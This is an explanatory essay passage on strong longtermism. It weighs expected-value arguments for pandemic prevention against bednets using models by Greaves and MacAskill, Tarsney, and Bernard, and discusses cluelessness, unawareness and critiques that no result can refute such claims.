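Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that in today's most important decisions, effects on the far future matter most. They mainly compare actions by expected value, the average benefit across possible outcomes. On this approach, uncertainty about whether an action will work lowers its expected value, but a large enough benefit can make up for that.

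Their pandemic example starts from estimates by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. In it, the chance of human extinction from a pandemic in the next 100 years is about 1 in 22,000, and spending $250 billion on health systems is assumed to reduce that risk by 1%. Each $100 then lowers the chance of extinction by about $1.8\times10^{-16}$. Multiplying this by the expected number of future people gives the benefit.

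| Expected number of future people | Lives gained per $100 on pandemics | Lives saved per $100 on bednets |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ (main estimate) | 200 million | 0.025 |
| $10^{18}$ (low estimate) | 200 | 0.025 |
| $10^{14}$ (restricted estimate) | 0.02 | 0.025 |

The restricted estimate assumes 10 billion people per century for a million years. The larger estimates also give some probability to people settling other planets or creating conscious software, which Greaves and MacAskill think it would be overconfident to rule out. These expected numbers depend mostly on the largest possible populations. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years raises it to a hundred times the restricted estimate.

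The inputs are very uncertain. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three methods give pandemic risks ranging from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the complaint that such figures are arbitrary, but they argue that reversing their overall conclusion would require unreasonable probabilities, which they acknowledge is contentious. On their low estimate, the benefit of pandemic spending could be overstated thousands of times and still exceed that of bed nets. This margin is reassuring if the only doubt is about the size of the benefit, but the same multiplication would favor almost any proposal, even an invented one, that promised a tiny reduction in extinction risk.

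### Effects that later events wipe out

A programme might save civilisation in 2080, but a war could still destroy it in 2200. Tarsney models this possibility by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide 10,000 years of healthy life, which he counts as one unit of value. Pandemic research would slightly raise the chance that civilisation still exists in 1,000 years, and he counts only the benefits after that date.

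Those benefits last until what he calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether the research succeeded. The event could be a catastrophe that destroys the civilisation the research had saved. It could also be the arrival of a new civilisation that would have replaced ours if we had died out. If people never leave the solar system, the expected value of the research is

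$$EV=p\,v_e\int_0^{T}e^{-rt}\,dt.$$

Here $p$ is the increase in the chance of surviving the first 1,000 years, $v_e$ is the value of civilisation on Earth per year, and $r$ is the expected number of nullifying events per year. The term $e^{-rt}$ is the chance that no nullifying event has happened by year $t$. Tarsney sets $v_e$ at 600,000 units, about the value of 6 billion healthy people, and stops counting at $T$ = 500 million years.

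He deliberately chooses a low $p$. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on survival for 1,000 years, it could raise the chance of surviving by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so $p=2\times10^{-14}$. The research then produces $1.2\times10^{-8}$ units a year, and it matches the public health programmes only if nullifying events come less often than about once every 83 million years.

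His other model assumes that people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light:

$$EV=p\int_0^{T}\left[v_e+v_s\,n(st)\right]e^{-rt}\,dt.$$

The speed is $s$, $n(st)$ is the number of stars within reach after $t$ years, and $v_s$ is the yearly value of each settled star, based on 300 million people. $T$ is $10^{14}$ years, roughly when the last stars burn out. Persistence matters far more in this model because the volume of settled space grows with the cube of time.

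| Average time between nullifying events | Value if people stay on Earth | Value if people settle space |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

In the space settlement case, the research breaks even at an annual rate of $r=0.000135$, or one event every 7,400 years. Near that rate, halving $r$ multiplies the value of the research by 16.

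Nobody knows $r$, so Tarsney also asks what happens if we give the favourable cases only a small probability. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people settle space and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that nullifying events come no more than once in a million years. That combination alone contributes 47 units, so the research easily has the higher expected value. Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives this challenge for someone who maximises expected value, but he is uneasy that the result may depend on such small probabilities. These probabilities are also hard to agree on. One of his reviewers suggested that the chance of some of his more ambitious space scenarios might be as low as $10^{-1000}$.

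Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of enormous benefits decide everything. Greaves and MacAskill consider a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but it almost certainly saves nobody. They think fanaticism is one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail. Their best reply uses a series of gambles, each slightly less likely to succeed than the one before but with a much bigger prize. Anyone who prefers the certain outcome at the start to the gamble at the end must at some step refuse a slightly lower chance of winning, however much bigger the prize, which also seems unreasonable.

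The ministry's adviser's figure of 0.1 percentage points is 1 in 1,000, which is not a tiny probability. It is about 33 million times what $1.5 billion would buy at Tarsney's cautious $p$. With a figure that large, later events matter much less. Even if people stay on Earth and a nullifying event comes every 1,000 years on average, the programme would be worth about 400 times as much as spending the same money on public health, counting benefits from 2100. So the decision depends mainly on whether to believe the adviser's figure.

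### Shrinking the estimate

A model that Duncan Webb proposed in 2021 treats an estimate as a noisy signal. Before seeing the estimate, a person has a prior, which is a belief about how much good such actions usually do. Afterwards she mixes the two, and the noisier the estimate, the closer she stays to her prior. If the prior is centred on zero, her new expectation for the benefit in year $t$ is

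$$\hat b_t=w_t\,s_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_t^2}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the estimate, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the prior, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the estimate's error, which grows with the horizon. If the two variances are equal, she keeps half of the estimate. She discounts the estimate because she doubts it, not because future people matter less.

David Bernard put numbers into this model for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He used surrogate-based predictions from eight development trials, with horizons of 1 to 20 years, and first corrected their average bias. Among predictions of the same result, the squared error grew by 0.0009 for each extra year of horizon, in squared standard deviations of the outcome. He set $\tau^2$ to 0.054, the variance of the true long-run effects in the trials, and assumed that the error would keep growing at the same rate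 indefinitely.

*Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* reports in its summary that the weight on an estimate falls to 10% at 561 years and 1% at 6,168 years, but its introduction gives 1,600 and 18,000 years. The results table in the full report and the formula both support the lower figures. The weight falls to 10% when the error variance is nine times the prior variance, which happens at 9 × 0.054 ÷ 0.0009 = 540 years. Rounding explains the small difference from 561.

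Even the better-supported number is very uncertain. The standard error of the yearly increase is 0.0011, which is larger than the increase, so the data are consistent with no growth in error. The table shows how much the answer changes under the alternatives Bernard tried, and the last column applies each one to a horizon of 75 years.

| How the error grows | Years until 10% of the estimate survives | Share surviving at 75 years |
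|---|---|---|
| Preferred estimate | 561 | 45% |
| Upper end of its 95% range | 158 | 19% |
| Without comparing predictions of the same result | 187 | 22% |
| Upper end of that range | 84 | 11% |
| Growth speeds up over time | 68 | 9% |
| Growth slows down over time | 13,276 | 78% |

Bernard chose the speeding-up and slowing-down patterns himself, because 20 years of data aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth. He also points out that cash grants and deworming may be a poor guide to other fields. The prior matters too, because if its variance grew as fast as the error, the horizon would make no difference. A reader of Rethink Priorities' report argues that the variance should instead shrink as the horizon lengthens, because an action can probably change the world much more in 10 years than in 10 million.

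In all six rows, the adviser's estimate gets more than the 5% weight needed to favour her programme over the nets, even if we treat the whole benefit as arriving in 2100. But Bernard's model assumes that estimates have no error at a horizon of zero, whereas the adviser's figure depends on guesses such as "one in 200" that would be doubtful at any horizon. If her typical error is five times as large as the typical difference between such programmes, her estimate gets a weight of $1/(1+25)$, or about 4%, and the nets are the better choice.

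*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a different kind of discount. The world may at some point change so much that past trends no longer help predict a policy's effects, so the paper weights benefits in year $t$ by the chance that this has not yet happened. If the yearly chance of such a change is 2%, a benefit 75 years away keeps 22% of its weight. At 4% it keeps 4.7%, which is almost exactly the ministry's break-even point. Nobody can measure whether the yearly chance is 2% or 4%.

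The two discounts differ much more over very long periods. Suppose an action brings the same benefit every year for a million years. With Bernard's preferred figures, the weights add up to about 600 years of full benefit. With a 2% yearly chance of losing the ability to predict, they add up to about 50. Both discounts remove most of the future value in the longtermist calculation. A longtermist can reply that extinction is an exception, because we can be nearly certain it would last, even if we predict everything else badly.

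### Not knowing whether the effect is good or bad

Shrinking an estimate towards zero never turns a benefit into a harm. A more serious worry is that we have no idea whether an action will do more good than harm. The philosopher James Lenman raised this objection in 2000, and Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016).

She gives the example of stopping on her way home from work to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of them by a few seconds, and then the people they meet, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds changes which child they conceive, so the lives of that child and all its descendants become effects of stopping. These effects don't fade or reliably cancel out, because a sum of many independent gains and losses tends to drift further from zero as more are added. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn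 out for the best.

Greaves accepts this conclusion about actual results but not about expected value. Stopping to help the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might walking on, and nothing makes either outcome more likely. These possibilities therefore cancel out, so stopping has the higher expected value because it helps her.

Lenman objects that this reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can contradict itself. If we know nothing about a book's colour, it seems to give red a probability of one half when the options are red and not red, but one in ten when we list ten colours. Greaves replies that this discredits only the unrestricted version of the principle. Doctors and scientists routinely rely on similar reasoning, and the two stories about the dictator match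 each other exactly.

She thinks the worry is justified in what she calls complex cases, where there are real but different reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is bednets. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails. If so, the problem is more widespread than she believes.

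Suppose the pandemic programme's faster detection lowers the risk of collapse by 0.1 percentage points, but publishing the virus sequences helps people who want to build weapons and raises it by 0.02 to 0.2 points. The programme's net effect then ranges from a 0.08-point reduction in risk to a 0.1-point increase.

The simplest response is to pick a single best guess from that range and act on it. Greaves instead explores keeping the whole range and asking which choices it allows. Under a liberal rule, an action is permissible unless some other action is better at every point in the range, so the ministry may either fund the programme or not, which gives it no guidance. Under a restrictive rule, an action is permissible only if no other action is better at any point, so both options are forbidden, which is useless to a ministry that has to choose one. Under a third rule, there is no definite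 answer about what the ministry may do.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that for the best long-run projects, no reasonable range includes failure. They are less confident of this than of their claim about single best guesses. Whether it holds for the ministry depends on the evidence about sequences and weapons, and also on what the ministry does. If it shares the dangerous sequences only with laboratories it has vetted, it may bring the possible harm below the benefit.

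Cluelessness is also a poor reason to buy bednets instead, because bednets are Greaves's own example of it. A minister who ignores the nets' uncertain effects on population but counts the programme's uncertain effects on weapons is using two different standards. She could ignore both sets of effects, but would then need to explain why effects stop mattering when they are hard to weigh.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

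The range from 0.08 to −0.1 covers only the effects someone has listed. Greaves and MacAskill consider a person in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. She would probably have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, because the value of hastening the scientific revolution would never have occurred to her. We may be making similar mistakes. If so, our probabilities leave out the considerations that matter most.

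They reply that this does not require a new way of making decisions. The medieval reformer could still act rationally on what she knew, just as a doctor can before the test results arrive. A planner can add an "everything else" category to her list of possibilities. The known options are worth as much as before, even if there are better ones that nobody has thought of.

The second part of the reply is weaker than it seems, because the planner still has to say how the programme changes the "everything else" category. Suppose its unforeseen effects on the risk add up to $u$ percentage points, so that the total benefit is $0.1+u$. If $u$ is zero on average, the adviser's estimate doesn't change. But this assumes that unforeseen benefits and harms are symmetric, which is plausible in the example of the old lady and the dictator. It is less plausible for a programme that creates a new agency with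 new powers and a growing collection of dangerous viruses, since projects of that kind may tend to go wrong in particular ways. Tarsney leaves open how strong the case for longtermism would be if unawareness had to be treated differently from ordinary probability.

Being unaware of some possibilities may still give us reason to prefer some actions over others. A stockpile of protective masks would help against any airborne virus, including one nobody has imagined, whereas a sequencing system that looks only for known virus families would miss any virus outside them.

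### Claims that no result can refute

Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani object to the whole approach. In *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, Chugg argues that focusing on the long term "destroys the means by which we make progress". He reasons that people improve things by trying something, finding their mistakes and correcting them. A charity that hands out bednets can count malaria cases and change its supplier if the nets tear, but a mistaken claim about 2100 can keep attracting money as long as people find it persuasive. The ministry should therefore prefer work with a clear measure of success.

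Masrani's *against longtermism*, written in 2020 about an earlier draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, objects that strong longtermism tells people to ignore consequences over the next 100 to 1,000 years. The 2021 version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper is milder because it allows that near-term benefits can be large. But it still holds that in the most important decisions, people can identify the best options by first looking only at effects on the far future. That would draw a ministry's attention away from the effects it can measure.

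One reply is that longtermists need less foresight than the critics suppose, because, as *Possible misconceptions about (strong) longtermism* points out, the world could enter some very persistent states fairly soon. The ministry doesn't have to predict the year 5000 if it can predict whether people will survive until 2100 and is confident that extinction would be permanent. This forecast is much shorter, but 75 years is still too long for the ministry to get useful feedback.

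Defenders can also point to sciences that predict far ahead. Astronomers expect Halley's comet back in 2061, and climatologists estimate how much warmer 2100 will be with and without cuts in emissions, which is a claim about the effect of an action. These forecasts deserve a lot of weight even before anyone can check them directly, because they rest on physical laws that people have tested many times over shorter periods. The adviser can cite similar tests for how quickly viruses spread, but not for how often a severe outbreak ends civilisation.

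Ignoring the long run is also an untested bet. A ministry that buys nets because it can count the results is betting that the monitoring programme would achieve less than 5% of what the adviser claims, and it will never find out whether it was right. Refusing to estimate is therefore not neutral, although this doesn't show which bet is better.

The critics are right that feedback has value, and the ministry can include that value in the comparison. Suppose that learning from results eventually lets the charity save twice as many people with the same money. For the programme to match the charity, the adviser's estimate would then need to deserve about 9% of its face value instead of 5%. To rule out the programme on these grounds alone, the critics would have to show that unchecked estimates deserve almost no weight, and the lack of feedback doesn't establish that. Their argument is much stronger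 against an organisation that makes only unchecked bets, because such an organisation couldn't discover that its judgement was bad.

Thorstad (2021) suggests in *The scope of longtermism* that the case for putting the long run first may hold for some decisions, but for fewer than many longtermists suppose.

### Four ways to decide

The ministry could act on its best estimate and fund the programme, since eight million lives is more than the nets' 375,000. This assumes that 0.1 percentage points is still its best estimate after every correction it knows how to make. If the proposal was the highest-scoring of 100, the ministry might have to divide the figure by five, as in the earlier example of selection, which leaves 1.6 million lives. If the adviser's "one in 200" should also have been one in 2,000, only 160,000 are left and the nets are better. The ministry would have to make such corrections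 before comparing the programmes, and accept that it may never learn whether they were right.

A standard discount for distance in time is simpler to apply and harder for an eager adviser to manipulate. But it assumes that the ministry knows the right rate, and there is very little evidence for any particular rate. A discount based only on the horizon would also cut an estimate for 2100 by the same share whether it was built on tested physics or invented, and an adviser who expected the discount could claim a bigger benefit to offset it.

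Another approach is to prefer actions that also have near-term benefits. At $4,000 a life, $20 million a year spent on nets saves 5,000 people a year. If the monitoring programme saved that many from influenza and other ordinary outbreaks, it would match the nets without any claim about civilisation. If it saved 4,000, the long-run benefit would only have to make up the remaining 1,000 a year, and the adviser's estimate would be enough to cover that even at 1% of its face value. The ministry would also get feedback on most of what it was paying for.

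This approach assumes that the design that works best against ordinary outbreaks also works against the worst ones. That could be wrong if officials put all the sampling stations where influenza is common and none near high-security laboratories. The approach would also pass over some valuable protections that may save nobody for decades, such as a stockpile for a pandemic far worse than any on record. Still, it seems the best starting point for a ministry that has to justify its spending to the public, when such a programme is available.

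The ministry could also keep its options open by running a pilot, paying for research or saving the money. Greaves and MacAskill argue that this strengthens their case, since even if no current project is good enough, the ministry might find one through research. They also suggest a fund that pays out when a good enough opportunity appears. Such funds can last a long time. Benjamin Franklin invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and by 1990 the money had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million. Greaves and MacAskill consider 2% a cautious estimate of the yearly risk that a fund fails or falls into the wrong hands. At that rate, a fund has about an 82% chance of lasting ten years.

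A ministry that waits is assuming that the danger will not arrive first and that later officials will know more. If the risk is spread evenly up to 2100, a ten-year delay loses about 13% of the programme's benefit. That loss could be worth accepting to find out whether the sequencing works and whether officials respond to warnings, because if either fails, the ministry would save most of $1.5 billion. But the ministry is unlikely to learn in ten more years how often a severe outbreak would end civilisation, so if it waits for that number before deciding, it will probably never decide.
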